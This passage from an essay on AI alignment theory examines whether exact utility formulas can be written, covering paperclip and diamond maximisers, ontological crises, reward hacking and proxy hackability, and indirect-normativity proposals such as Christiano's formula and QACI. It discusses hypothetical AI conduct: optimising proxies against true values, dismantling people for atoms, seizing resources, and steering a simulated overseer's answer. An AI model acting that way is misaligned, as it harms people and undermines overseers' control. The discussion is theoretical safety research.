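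A better remedy is to make the agent take each action now and then, so that it learns what each one leads to. This can work for an agent that plays many similar games, but not for a genie that chooses one table once. Updateless decision theory deals with the two copies, but it faces Schwarz's objection to its close relative, that it requires reasoning from a logical impossibility.

If Fallenstein's genie is outside every *q*, then *U*(*q*, *p*) can't take the simulated villagers into account, however carefully the author writes it. This is a drawback of putting the genie outside the world with Alexei, which might otherwise seem fair because the genie is an impossible ideal. Putting the genie inside lets *U* count the villagers, but the genie then has Emmy's problem of working out what would happen if it chose a different table.

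## Defining paperclips exactly

Mennen's formula can count paperclips only once its author has defined them, and Fallenstein thought someone might manage this. LessWrong's definition, which multiplies the number of paperclips by the seconds each one lasts, is a good start. A thousand paperclips that last an hour are worth 3.6 million points. But a genie couldn't evaluate the definition yet, because it doesn't specify what a paperclip is.

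### What the usual definition leaves open

An author might begin with "a piece of bent steel wire that can hold sheets of paper together". This excludes plastic paperclips and includes hairpins. The author also has to decide whether to count a paperclip that lacks its last bend, one that somebody has straightened, and an exact copy inside a computer simulation. People who buy paperclips can leave such cases vague, but a genie looks for whatever scores highest, so it will choose borderline objects if they take fewer resources to make than ordinary ones.

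Size matters for the same reason, since each paperclip earns the same points however small it is. A paperclip one-tenth as long, wide and thick needs a thousandth of the steel, so the genie can make a thousand times as many. If the formula sets no minimum size, the genie will keep shrinking them until they are a few atoms thick. The author could require every paperclip to be able to hold ten sheets of ordinary paper, but the formula would then need a definition of paper. Whether a paperclip can hold the sheets also depends on what would happen if someone tried, which a record of events doesn't contain, just as it didn't contain Alice's chance to recommend Bob. Awarding points by weight would remove the reason to shrink paperclips, but one the size of a mountain would then earn as many points as trillions of ordinary ones.

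Some questions that look difficult don't matter. The score depends only on the number of paperclips at each moment, so one that lasts ten seconds scores the same as two that last five seconds each, one after the other. If someone replaces a paperclip's atoms one by one, the author therefore needn't decide whether it is still the same paperclip. Past paperclips don't matter either, because they add the same amount to every table's score.

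The same goes for paperclips too far away for the agent to affect, but only if there are finitely many of them. If the universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, every table has an infinite total, so making a billion more is no better than making none. The author could count only paperclips within a certain distance of Earth, or only those that wouldn't have existed under some default table. These two formulas could lead the genie to choose different tables.

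### Paperclips in the Game of Life

A toy universe such as the Game of Life removes most of these difficulties. The mathematician John Conway invented the game in 1970. It takes place on a grid of square cells that are either live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

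Let a "paperclip" be an isolated 2 × 2 block: four live cells in a square, with twelve dead cells around them. Each live cell has three live neighbours and therefore survives. A dead cell beside the block touches at most two of its live cells, so the block can't grow. If nothing disturbs it, it lasts for ever. The genie counts paperclips by counting the 4 × 4 windows of the grid in which the middle four cells are live and the other twelve are dead.

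Suppose an agent can switch a few cells at the edge of the grid on and off, and its world ends after step 1,000. The agent can choose between two tables.

| | Blocks | Count at the end | Sum over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | 3 from step 100 to step 1,000 | 3 | 3 × 901 = 2,703 |
| Table B | 5 at step 1,000 only | 5 | 5 |

A formula that counts the paperclips at the end gives B the higher score, while one that adds up the counts over time favours A. Both are exact formulas for paperclips. LessWrong's definition adds up the counts over time, but someone collecting paperclips for use on the last day would want the formula that counts them at the end.

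The result also depends on the last step. Suppose the world continues after step 1,000 and all the blocks survive. By step *T*, table A has earned 3(*T* − 99) points and table B has earned 5(*T* − 999). A leads until step 2,349, when both have 6,750 points, and B leads after that. If the world never ends, both totals are infinite. The author can avoid this by multiplying the count at step *t* by *γᵗ*, but then has to pick *γ*. A wins by 2,714 to 1,838 if *γ* is 0.999, but B wins by 45,242 to 29,701 if it is 0.9999.

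Even the word "isolated" changes the count substantially. Without it, a solid ten-by-ten square of live cells would contain 81 overlapping paperclips, whereas at most nine isolated ones fit in the same space.

Still, Fallenstein's claim is true in this universe. Once the author has made these choices, the formula takes one line. The author knows the laws of the world completely, and a paperclip is a pattern in the things those laws describe.

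### When the cells are made of smaller cells

Enthusiasts have built very large Life patterns that each behave like a single cell of Life. A grid of these patterns runs the same game on a larger scale, including its blocks. Suppose our author has only seen the larger scale and believes its cells are the basic ones, then discovers that each is a machine made of a million smaller cells.

The formula counts isolated 2 × 2 blocks of basic cells, which are now the small cells. Suppose each machine has 40 tiny blocks among its working parts when it is on and 50 when it is off. A region of 100 machines that are all off scores 5,000. If four of them switch on to form a large paperclip, the region scores 4,960. Each paperclip of the kind the author had in mind therefore lowers the score by 40, so a genie that follows the formula will avoid making them.

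The definition could be repaired by reading each machine as live or dead and looking for blocks in the result, but a machine may need thousands of small steps to complete one large step, and halfway through it may not be clearly live or dead. The author also has to decide whether the tiny blocks count as paperclips, since they fit the original definition exactly.

### Translating a goal into a new model

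An agent in this position faces an ontological crisis, a term from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An ontology here is the set of basic things a model uses to describe the world. The agent has adopted a better model, but its goal still refers to things in the old one. In de Blanc's example, an agent that learned classical physics wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer tell which states of the world are good.

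De Blanc's solution is to translate new states into old ones. A function *φ* takes each state of the new model and returns a probability for each state of the old one. The agent then values a new state at the average utility of the old states it might correspond to. Choosing *φ* is the difficult part. De Blanc also uses a second function, written *φ*⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse, to translate old states into new ones.

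A good pair of functions lets each model stand in for the other. The agent can take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc chooses the functions that make the total mismatch as small as possible:

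Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ*) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*φ*⁻¹).

Here *T*ˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states after action *x*, and *A* holds the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero only if they are the same.

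De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random functions and improved them little by little. It got stuck in several different places, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

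| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new right end gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect. The translation is less convincing for other goals. If the agent had wanted to be in the second cell, the new second cell would get a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, and it isn't clear that the middle cell should get half as much. Predictions that go through the old model are also imperfect. An agent that moves right from the new second cell arrives in the third, but the prediction gives the third cell a probability of only 28% and the fourth 72%.

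De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped it would lead others to work on the problem. It applies only to finite-state models that share the same actions and sensors, and it is too slow for large models. De Blanc left models with different time steps for later work, so the method doesn't yet cover Life cells made of smaller cells.

A further problem arises because de Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how anyone labels their states. Suppose a sealed box either contains a paperclip or doesn't, and the agent could never do or see anything that would reveal which. The two states then have the same structure. A translation that swaps them has the same mismatch as one that doesn't, so the agent could end up preferring the empty box. Someone who wants real paperclips rather than images of them cares about this sort of difference.

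### The diamond maximiser

Paperclips are a troublesome goal partly because people never needed to define "paperclip" precisely. Yudkowsky (2015) therefore chose a more precisely defined goal in *Diamond maximizer*, a page on the reference site Arbital. The task is to specify a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on an impossibly powerful computer.

A carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. It counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend as diamond. Relativity makes "time" ambiguous, since a clock on a spaceship at 87% of the speed of light runs at half the rate of one on Earth, so the definition uses the time that passes for the atom itself. It leaves open exactly what "bond" means and how to count atoms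 in a quantum system. Yudkowsky thought that any precise answer would do, as long as only things that people would call diamond could achieve the highest score.

Meeting this condition is easier than getting every case right. The definition wrongly counts the central atom of neopentane, a gas with five carbon atoms per molecule, as diamond. This does no harm, because only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms counts, whereas almost every atom inside a large diamond does, so the genie would still make diamonds. A more serious mistake appeared in an early wording of the goal, which asked for bonds to three other carbon atoms until a reader of the Arbital page questioned the number. Carbon atoms with three such bonds form graphite, so a genie given that wording might have filled the universe with graphite instead of diamond.

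Even with the right number, nobody knows how to write the program. A diamond maximiser that runs on a physical computer would share Emmy's difficulties, and it might also meet predictors like Omega. Yudkowsky describes an easier version that avoids these problems by placing the computer outside the world and having no one predict what the agent will do. This version is close to Fallenstein's genie. Yudkowsky thought the main remaining difficulty would probably be connecting "carbon atom" to the agent's model of the world, which he called ontology identification. Another reader doubted that making diamonds was much easier than achieving what people really care about.

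### Finding atoms inside a program

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) uses the same goal to show where the gap is. The goal is about atoms, but the genie's hypotheses are programs, which may store atoms in any form or not at all. The genie has to find the atoms in each program before it can score a table. Soares expected any detailed and accurate model of our world to have some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, but thought the correspondence might be convoluted and full of exceptions. He called de Blanc's work preliminary and the problem open.

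A LessWrong commenter argued that someone would have to teach AIXI what a paperclip is in every mathematically possible world or find a way to single out ours, and that both seemed infeasible.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives an extreme case. One program might predict a camera's images by simulating a whole universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works out what the camera will show. To find the diamonds in our world, the formula would have to locate the civilisation within the program and interpret its thoughts, which would work only if the civilisation had kept a count of our diamonds.

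The natural response is to allow only hypotheses in which the atoms are easy to find, but then the genie can't describe our universe correctly. Suppose every hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms, and the program marks each carbon atom with a 6 and lists the atoms it is bonded to. To measure diamond, the formula counts the 6s with exactly four 6s in their lists. But our universe isn't made of classical atoms, and the genie will see evidence of quantum physics. Its simplest available explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. It will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer, and nobody knows what it would do to achieve this.

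Adding quantum hypotheses doesn't help unless the formula can find diamonds in them too. Suppose the genie is 99.9999% sure that the world is quantum, but the formula scores every quantum world 0 because it finds no classical carbon there. Table A turns a planet into diamond. Table B makes no diamond that we would recognise, but would lead to ten more diamond atoms outside the computer if the remaining one-in-a-million hypothesis were true. Table A scores 0 and table B scores 0.00001, so the genie chooses B. The formula makes it ignore the quantum worlds, even though it correctly believes they are far more likely.

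A sensible agent would presumably decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons. No one has a general formula for making such decisions, and physics alone doesn't always settle them. An agent that used to count carbon atoms and then discovers neutrons can see that carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds but is heavier and radioactive. Whether it still counts depends on what the agent wanted carbon for, which the old formula may not have recorded. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this question by allowing any number of neutrons, but only because he already knew about neutrons.

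Another approach is to write the hypotheses as causal models, so that the formula can refer to whatever usually causes pictures of diamonds. This reference is much harder to write for arbitrary programs, which need not represent causes recognisably. The approach might still fail, because a causal model can describe a computer that runs some other program, and the diamonds are then hidden inside that program. The agent could also ask its programmers about doubtful cases. But if its formula describes a programmer as something made of carbon atoms, the agent first has to find the programmers in its new model, just as it has to find the diamonds.

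An ordinary AI would probably face the problem long before it discovered new physics. It might use one model of an aeroplane for aerodynamics and another for chemistry, and the best way to represent a diamond could change whenever it improved its models. A genie with unlimited computing power can avoid this part of the problem by describing everything at the most basic level, but it still has to find out what that level is.

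*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argued that the name "ontology identification problem" covers a range of problems, some harder than others. One large group concerns changes in how finely a model divides the world. The Life example supports this view. Every large cell corresponds to a definite machine, so an author who knows how the machines work can write most of the translation directly. The step from atoms to quantum fields is harder, because an atom isn't always a well-defined object in the new theory.

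### Recent work on translating concepts

Work from the last two years states more clearly what a translation would have to achieve. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that a person and an AI each describe any history of the world by a list of numbers, called features. A "linear ontology translation" is a single linear function that turns the AI's list into the person's for every history. For example, if the person counts paperclips and the AI counts steel and plastic ones separately, the translation adds the AI's two numbers. Any utility function that is linear in the person's features can then be rewritten exactly in terms of the AI's. This definition gives an author a precise target, but to check a proposed translation, the author needs the correct features for every history, including histories that the old model can't describe.

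In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when a translation is certain to exist. Suppose a person and a genie make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. The person wants a guarantee that the genie's variables, whatever they are, determine the person's own. Wentworth and Lorell proved that this guarantee holds if the person's variable meets two conditions. First, any one part of the data is enough to work out its value. Second, once its value is known, the parts give no further information about one another.

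Temperature is their standard example. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium can be determined from any sizeable chunk of it. Given the temperature, the exact state of one chunk provides almost no information about a distant one. Any model whose hidden variables account for what the chunks have in common must therefore include the temperature in some form.

The first condition is unavoidable. If there are only two chunks, the genie could use the complete state of either one as its hidden variable, since that trivially accounts for everything the two share. The person's variable must therefore be recoverable from each chunk alone.

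The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, then a thousand times more. The side that came up more often in the first batch nearly always does so in the second. On average, seeing one batch leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that would have extended the result to variables recoverable only with some randomness, but later added that it had a fatal flaw and the question was still open.

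A paperclip design might meet the conditions. You can learn the shared shape from any paperclip a factory makes, and once you know it, you can't learn anything about one paperclip's scratches from another's. The number of paperclips in the universe doesn't meet the conditions, because you can't learn it by looking in one drawer. A formula would have to use the shared shape to recognise paperclips and then count them separately. The theorem also assumes that the person and the genie divide the data into parts in the same way. It guarantees only that the genie's model contains the information. The complete state of a program that simulates our world would contain it too, but the author wouldn't know where to look.

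In *The Plan*, a progress report on 2025, Wentworth and Lorell expected people's understanding to remain the main limit even if AI systems took over some of the work, because someone has to be able to tell real progress from plausible nonsense.

Experiments also suggest that different AI systems develop similar concepts. Huh and colleagues (2024) argued that as systems become more capable and general, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that much of the apparent overall match was a side effect of the systems' size, but that there was more reliable evidence that systems agree about which items are most alike. Such agreement could help a genie recognise that hairpins resemble paperclips, but it wouldn't settle exactly which objects count as paperclips.

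### Two readings of Fallenstein's remark

Fallenstein may have meant that "paperclip" itself is simple enough to define. The decisions about size, plastic and end dates count against this less than they seem to. People who write a formula for their own preferences can get it wrong, because the formula may leave out things they already care about. An imaginary paperclip maximiser has no earlier preferences for the formula to match, so the author can rule that plastic doesn't count and the result is still a paperclip maximiser. The author has much less freedom with ontology. If a rule about steel wire doesn't refer to anything in the genie's best model of the world, the agent won't make paperclips of any kind.

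The author also can't correct a bad ruling later by reasoning with the agent. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* warns against imagining the agent as a boss whom a clever employee might persuade. Keeping people alive to make paperclips and trade them would produce some paperclips, but taking people apart and using their atoms for better paperclip-making machines would produce more. Keeping people for the advice they could give as they gained experience fails for a similar reason, since the agent could learn more by storing the contents of their brains and simulating a far wider range of lives. An argument can change what the agent does only if it points to a plan that yields more paperclips than any other the agent has found, and the agent has already considered every plan. If the formula rewards specks of steel too small to hold paper, telling the agent that nobody meant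 this won't change its plan.

On the other reading, paperclips stand for any goal simple enough to write down. This makes Fallenstein's claim easier to defend, because the author can choose a goal that suits the available mathematics. Isolated blocks in the Game of Life would work, as would a goal defined entirely over the agent's observations, like AIXI's reward. But these examples show only that some agents have exact formulas, not that anyone can write one for an agent that wants a particular kind of object in our universe. Maximising diamond was supposed to be about as simple as such a goal could be, and that problem is still open.

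LessWrong's wiki has moved away from the literal paperclip. In September 2020, the entry was called *Paperclip Maximizer* and explained that paperclips were a good illustration because nobody was likely to build such an AI and the goal had little emotional weight. By April 2023, it was called *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* and described an AI that fills the universe with tiny molecular shapes. Many people had taken the original story to be about an AI whose makers told it to make paperclips. According to the entry, Yudkowsky has since said he meant a different failure, in which people give an AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to them. One user objected that this was a different idea, not a new name for the old one.

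The objection seems fair for formulas. The new name partly fits the second reading, since it no longer matters what the worthless objects are. But nobody writes a formula for squiggles. The AI acquires the goal in training, in terms of the concepts it has by then, so it needs no human definition of a squiggle. Whoever writes Fallenstein's formula has to supply the definition in advance, for a genie whose model of the world they have never seen.

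## Human preferences and formulas that point to a procedure

Unlike an imaginary paperclip maximiser, people already have preferences that a formula can get wrong. Fallenstein didn't explain why an unmodified human couldn't write those preferences down exactly, but several reasons come from readers of *Why you must maximize expected utility* and from decades of research in psychology.

### Why people can't write the formula

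One reader commented that people have circular preferences, and admitted to having them too. Another replied that it isn't hard to notice your own if you compare three or more options in pairs. Others said that when they noticed such a circle, they treated it as a fault and tried to fix it. That seems sensible, but it means the formula can't simply copy the person's choices. The formula's author has to decide which preference in the circle is the mistake.

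People's choices also depend on the wording of the options. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most (72%) chose the certain programme. When other people read that "400 people will die" under the same programme, only 22% chose it. Both descriptions refer to the same outcome, so a formula that scores outcomes must give them the same score, and people's choices don't show which programme it should score higher.

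Asking people to explain their preferences may not help. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked for reasons. People noticed only about a quarter of the switches, and some praised features that the face they had chosen didn't have.

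A commenter under Fallenstein's post suggested that human motivations come from at least three kinds of process, which often conflict. Muehlhauser and Helm similarly argued in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) that human values are complex and difficult to specify. Even someone with ten values that traded off at fixed rates would have to state nine of those rates. Real rates vary, since a first close friend is worth more than a fortieth.

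Wei Dai hoped bargaining theory might help with these rates, while Fallenstein thought each person was responsible for choosing their own. Another reader was not "prepared to start culling my internal Congress" for the sake of a coherent utility function. On Fallenstein's view, an author has no correct rate to find until the person chooses one, whereas on Dai's the person may choose a wrong rate and discover the error only after the genie has acted on it.

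### What a nearly right formula does

An author who can't write an exact formula might settle for one that is nearly right. Suppose someone has seven free evenings a week, and an evening with friends is really worth 3 points to them and an evening of music practice 2. Only three plans are available. One formula leaves out friends, and another values an evening with them at 2.5 points instead of 3.

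| Plan | Evenings with friends | Evenings of practice | True value | Formula without friends | Formula with 2.5 for friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Moving from A to B improves the true value and both formulas' scores. Moving from B to C raises the first formula's score from 10 to 14, so a genie with that formula would choose C, even though the true value falls from 16 to 14.

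Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a true reward and a proxy "hackable" if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. They proved that, for Markov rewards in a fixed environment, hackability is almost unavoidable when the agent may use any stochastic policy, one that can choose actions at random. If no change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other, then either one reward gives every policy the same score or the two rank all policies identically. The result also holds for any smaller set that contains some policy and all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

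This is because a policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each act in each state, so each reward is like a slope that rises steadily in one direction. If the true slope rises due north and the proxy rises one degree east of north, a walker who heads very slightly south of due east climbs the proxy while descending the true slope. This is impossible only when both slopes rise in exactly the same direction.

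The second formula in the example shows the effect. It correctly ranks the three plans as B, C, A. But the person may also be able to choose at random, with a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of B. This mixture is truly worth 14.5, but the formula gives it 13.5 and so ranks it below C, which is worth only 14.

For a finite set of policies, such as deterministic tables of a fixed length, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy can be safe even if it ranks the policies differently from the true reward. Except in degenerate cases, such as a set of two policies, there is some proxy that does this without reversing any pair, for example by treating two unequal policies as tied. Fallenstein's genie has finitely many options, so this more hopeful result applies. But it shows only that safe proxies exist, and an author who can't survey the tables can't check that a particular formula is one of them.

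The theorem is also stricter than a genie needs, because it forbids reversals anywhere in the ranking and a genie acts only on the top entry. If a formula's score for every table is within *δ* of the table's true value, the genie's choice is at most 2*δ* worse than the best available table. The formula with 2.5 for friends is never wrong by more than 1 point, so the genie's choice is at most 2 points worse than the best.

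*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, warns that optimising even a reasonable approximation to the true utility function will give extremely different results from optimising the function itself. This is right if the approximation is good for ordinary policies but fails for a few strange ones, since an optimiser will find those few. The warning doesn't apply if the approximation is close for every policy, but the formula's author can hardly test for that, because the possible policies include ones no human has ever imagined.

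### Christiano's person in a room

A formula can describe a procedure for finding out what is valuable instead of listing it. Bostrom called this indirect normativity. *Indirect decision theory*, a page on Arbital, defines the utility of a world as how good the page's author would judge that world to be "after an idealized process of reflection". This definition isn't yet a formula because it doesn't specify the process.

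Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify the process exactly. The formula begins with a large amount of data about one person, such as recordings of their brain. It defines a program, *H*, as the simplest model that explains the data, and a virtual environment, *T*, in which *H* has a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The simulated person can think for as long as they like, bring in simulated colleagues, and finally produce an answer, which is the utility.

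*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining a number as "how many primes there are below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰". The definition is precise, although nobody can carry out the calculation. The formula's author need only supply the data, the rule for choosing *H* and the description of *T*. The optimiser has to work out or estimate what the simulated person would answer. The simulated person decides the ethical questions, as well as the trade-offs that Fallenstein thought people should make for themselves.

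In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, Christiano explained that the answer would probably be a single number instead of a function. The person could write a program that simulates the real world, including the AI, and returns a number that depends on how things turn out. The AI would try to maximise that number.

One critic in the discussion compared the plan to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon to work on the problem. The critic thought that if simulated researchers could work out what to value, real ones should do it now. A supporter replied that the AI wouldn't have to run the simulation, only reason about its likely result, much as people can already guess that the simulated person wouldn't recommend torture.

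Another critic argued that this guess doesn't come from the formula. Suppose the author replaces the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse, and tells the AI to search for the data that fits the code. The new formula defines the same person and therefore the same utility. People would still guess that it forbids torture, but an AI that knew only the formula could learn nothing about the person. So an AI may not be able to derive an answer that people can predict. The AI would have to learn about the person from outside the formula, for example by watching or asking the people who wrote it, as Christiano hoped it would.

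In practice, an AI that couldn't predict the answer might gather enormous resources to calculate it. Some participants feared that it would destroy the world before learning that this was wrong. Others thought that an AI clever enough to take over the world for this purpose could also work out that it should do so without destroying anything.

These difficulties wouldn't stop a genie, which could reverse the hash and run the whole simulation before choosing a table. But if the simulation has experiences, the genie will have created someone who spends centuries in a virtual room. Like the simulated villagers, that person lives through all of this before any table takes effect.

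### Whether the person would give a good answer

Other objections hold even for a genie with unlimited computing power. The simplest model of the data may describe something other than the person. In an earlier post, *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), Christiano noted that if the whole universe has a short description, the best way to specify a human's behaviour may be to give that description and point to the human inside it. The definition then fails to isolate anything about the human alone. Similarly, if someone with far greater resources is simulating the human, the simplest explanation of the data might involve the simulator, who could then influence what *H* does next.

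Christiano was less worried that small errors would ruin the model. In a comment on *What is paul-boxing?*, he accepted that a slightly damaged simulation of a mind makes bad predictions, but thought this made a person easier to specify, because observations would quickly rule out the damaged versions. He also wrote that a later approach had mostly replaced the rule about the simplest model, and that the more important idea was probably to see what a person would do in a favourable environment.

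Participants in the LessWrong discussion also criticised the favourable environment. One imagined being kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend life answering a moral question, and suggested that after ten years such a person might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably start by making the environment extremely pleasant and creating a community to work with. The first participant answered that the person might then create an attractive companion and put off the question for ever, and that small early decisions about the environment could change the final answer. Another participant thought that organising a society of simulated people and preventing its values from drifting was far too hard for one person.

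Christiano pointed out another way the situation could change someone's values. A person who finds a computer of unlimited power in the room will realise they are in a hypothetical situation, and may change their mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that whoever writes the formula makes moral decisions by choosing what to simulate. Hunger, for example, could be left out because it makes people less charitable and less able to think, but people also learn sympathy from being able to suffer. Someone also has to choose the person and decide how long they may think. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the formula is neutral. It is less damaging if the simulated person is wise enough to notice a bad choice and correct for it, but nobody can tell in advance how wise they must be. The first objection in the LessWrong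 discussion was that the method would fail if the person simulated were a village fool.

The AI might also influence the answer. If the simulated person studies how the AI would behave before settling on a goal, the AI can behave in whatever way leads to a goal that is easy to achieve. This requires no communication between them, just as Omega's payment in counterfactual mugging depends only on a prediction. A participant suggested making the person's program take no input and never run the AI. Christiano agreed that the person should avoid modelling the AI at first, but thought they would eventually need to, because that is how they would control it.

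Other powerful agents could try the same thing. *An argument against indirect normativity* prompted a discussion of blackmail, in which a distant agent makes threats that the AI can predict. One reply accepted that blackmail could take control of an AI that wasn't designed to resist it, but pointed out that the problem isn't specific to indirect normativity, since an AI with an explicit list of values could face the same threats. Nobody knew how to describe an arrangement in which blackmail never benefits the blackmailer.

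Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, the formula was the first exact goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. He didn't consider it an adequate solution. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), he and two colleagues tried a version that refers only to people living in the real world, who can pass the judgement on, step by step, to later people they trust. This avoids the strange room. But a later person who notices that an early step was a mistake may not want to report it, since undoing the mistake could mean that they never exist.

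### A question, an answer and a day in between

Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", replaces the brain data with two computer files. Before the AI starts, a user receives a file of random data, called the question, and has a fixed time, such as a day, to write a second file, called the answer. The formula contains exact copies of both files and finds where they occur in each hypothesis about the world. It then replaces the question with a different one, runs the hypothesis forward for the day, and reads the answer the user would have written.

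The new question can be what the AI should do, along with an explanation of the situation. If a day isn't long enough, the user can answer with notes and a further question, which the formula passes to the user in another copy of the same day. A thousand such days amount to nearly three years of work, although each version of the user lives through only one. The last answer contains a rule for scoring the AI's actions.

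Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, wrote this out as mathematics and believed they had "most critical details filled in". They had to define the hypotheses and their weights, what it means for a file to be at a certain place in a hypothesis, and what it means to change the file and nothing else. The optimiser has to estimate what the user would write, and the user has to do almost everything else. According to *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, this may include choosing a decision theory and dealing with the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The AI needs to make only one decision, because that decision can be to run itself again with different inputs.

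QACI's supporters think that this target is easier to specify than diamond. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, which discusses the plans of Leake's research group, argues that a diamond maximiser needs a definition of diamond that still holds under any change in physics, whereas QACI needs only strings of data with a causal connection to a human. If that human wanted to maximise diamonds, QACI would solve the diamond problem too. The tradeoff is that the user decides what the AI does, which Orthogonal intended.

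The argument has some force, because a string of bits has an exact definition and "carbon atom" may not, but it doesn't fully remove the ontology problem. The formula must still find the string inside a program that may represent the world in any form, and a complicated enough way of reading a program can find any string in it. Leake and Persson deal with this by giving more weight to simple ways of locating the file. But a copy of the question on a backup disk is also simple to locate, and changing that copy wouldn't change what the user reads. Someone who knew the files could also plant copies, which brings back Christiano's worry about a simulator.

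The chain of days is another weak point. If each day has a 0.1% chance of going wrong in a way that later days don't correct, a chain of a thousand days succeeds only about 37% of the time. The user could have several copies of each day check one another, but the copies would share the same blind spots. They would also know that they might be hypothetical, because a question that explains the situation would have to include that fact.

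Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* defends the plan through a conversation between characters from a Japanese animated series. A genie could use the finished formula at once, but Leake's group also needed a real AI that pursues an exact formal goal, and building one is a separate unsolved problem. As of October 2026, QACI seems to remain an unimplemented proposal, like Christiano's.

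### Reading preferences off the world

Caspar Oesterheld took a more direct approach in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (2016). Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best world is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Oesterheld's formula applies to cellular automata, simple universes like the Game of Life. It treats structures in the grid as possible agents and uses Bayes' rule to estimate which utility function each one has. It then scores a history by adding up the expected utilities.

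Suppose a pattern's behaviour makes it 70% likely that it wants a certain block to survive and 30% likely that it wants the block to disappear, and that satisfying either preference is worth 1 point. The pattern then adds 0.7 to the score of a history in which the block survives and 0.3 to the score of one in which it doesn't. The genie only has to calculate the score, without simulating a philosopher. But the author has to supply the prior over utility functions, the probability that an agent with a given utility function would behave in a given way, and a common scale for comparing different agents' utilities. Oesterheld described the result as a first step that nobody could apply immediately.

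The probability of behaviour given a utility function is especially hard to specify, because people make mistakes. Someone who keeps buying cigarettes may want to smoke, or may want to stop but lack the willpower. In *Policy Alignment*, Abram Demski summarises work by Stuart Armstrong showing that an observer can attribute any values at all to a person by assuming the right kind of irrationality. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't seem to help, because "she always does the opposite of what she wants" is about as simple as "she always does what she wants" and fits her behaviour equally well.

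June Ku's proposal MetaEthical.AI tries to handle this by starting from complete models of people's brains, finding the decision procedure each brain carries out, and working out what a more rational version would value. In a discussion of Ku's talk, *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, one reader preferred Christiano's formula because it assumed less about the nature of ethics. The reader also doubted that people's deepest principles determine their moral views, because the status competition around them seems to matter so much.

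### Whose probabilities the formula should use

Fallenstein's formula contains the author's utilities but takes its probabilities from the genie. In 2018, Demski argued that this division may be a mistake even when people are perfectly rational. A person's choices reveal a combination of probability and utility, and shifting weight between the two need not change any choice. His example is an agent that maximises love and ignores all evidence that love isn't real. The agent may think it extremely unlikely that love isn't real, or it may not care what happens in that case, and an observer couldn't tell which from its choices.

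The example of an umbrella shows why this matters for the genie. The table gives the utility lost on a wet day without an umbrella and on a dry day with one.

| | Chance of rain | Loss if wet without umbrella | Loss if dry with umbrella | Expected loss without umbrella | Expected loss with umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
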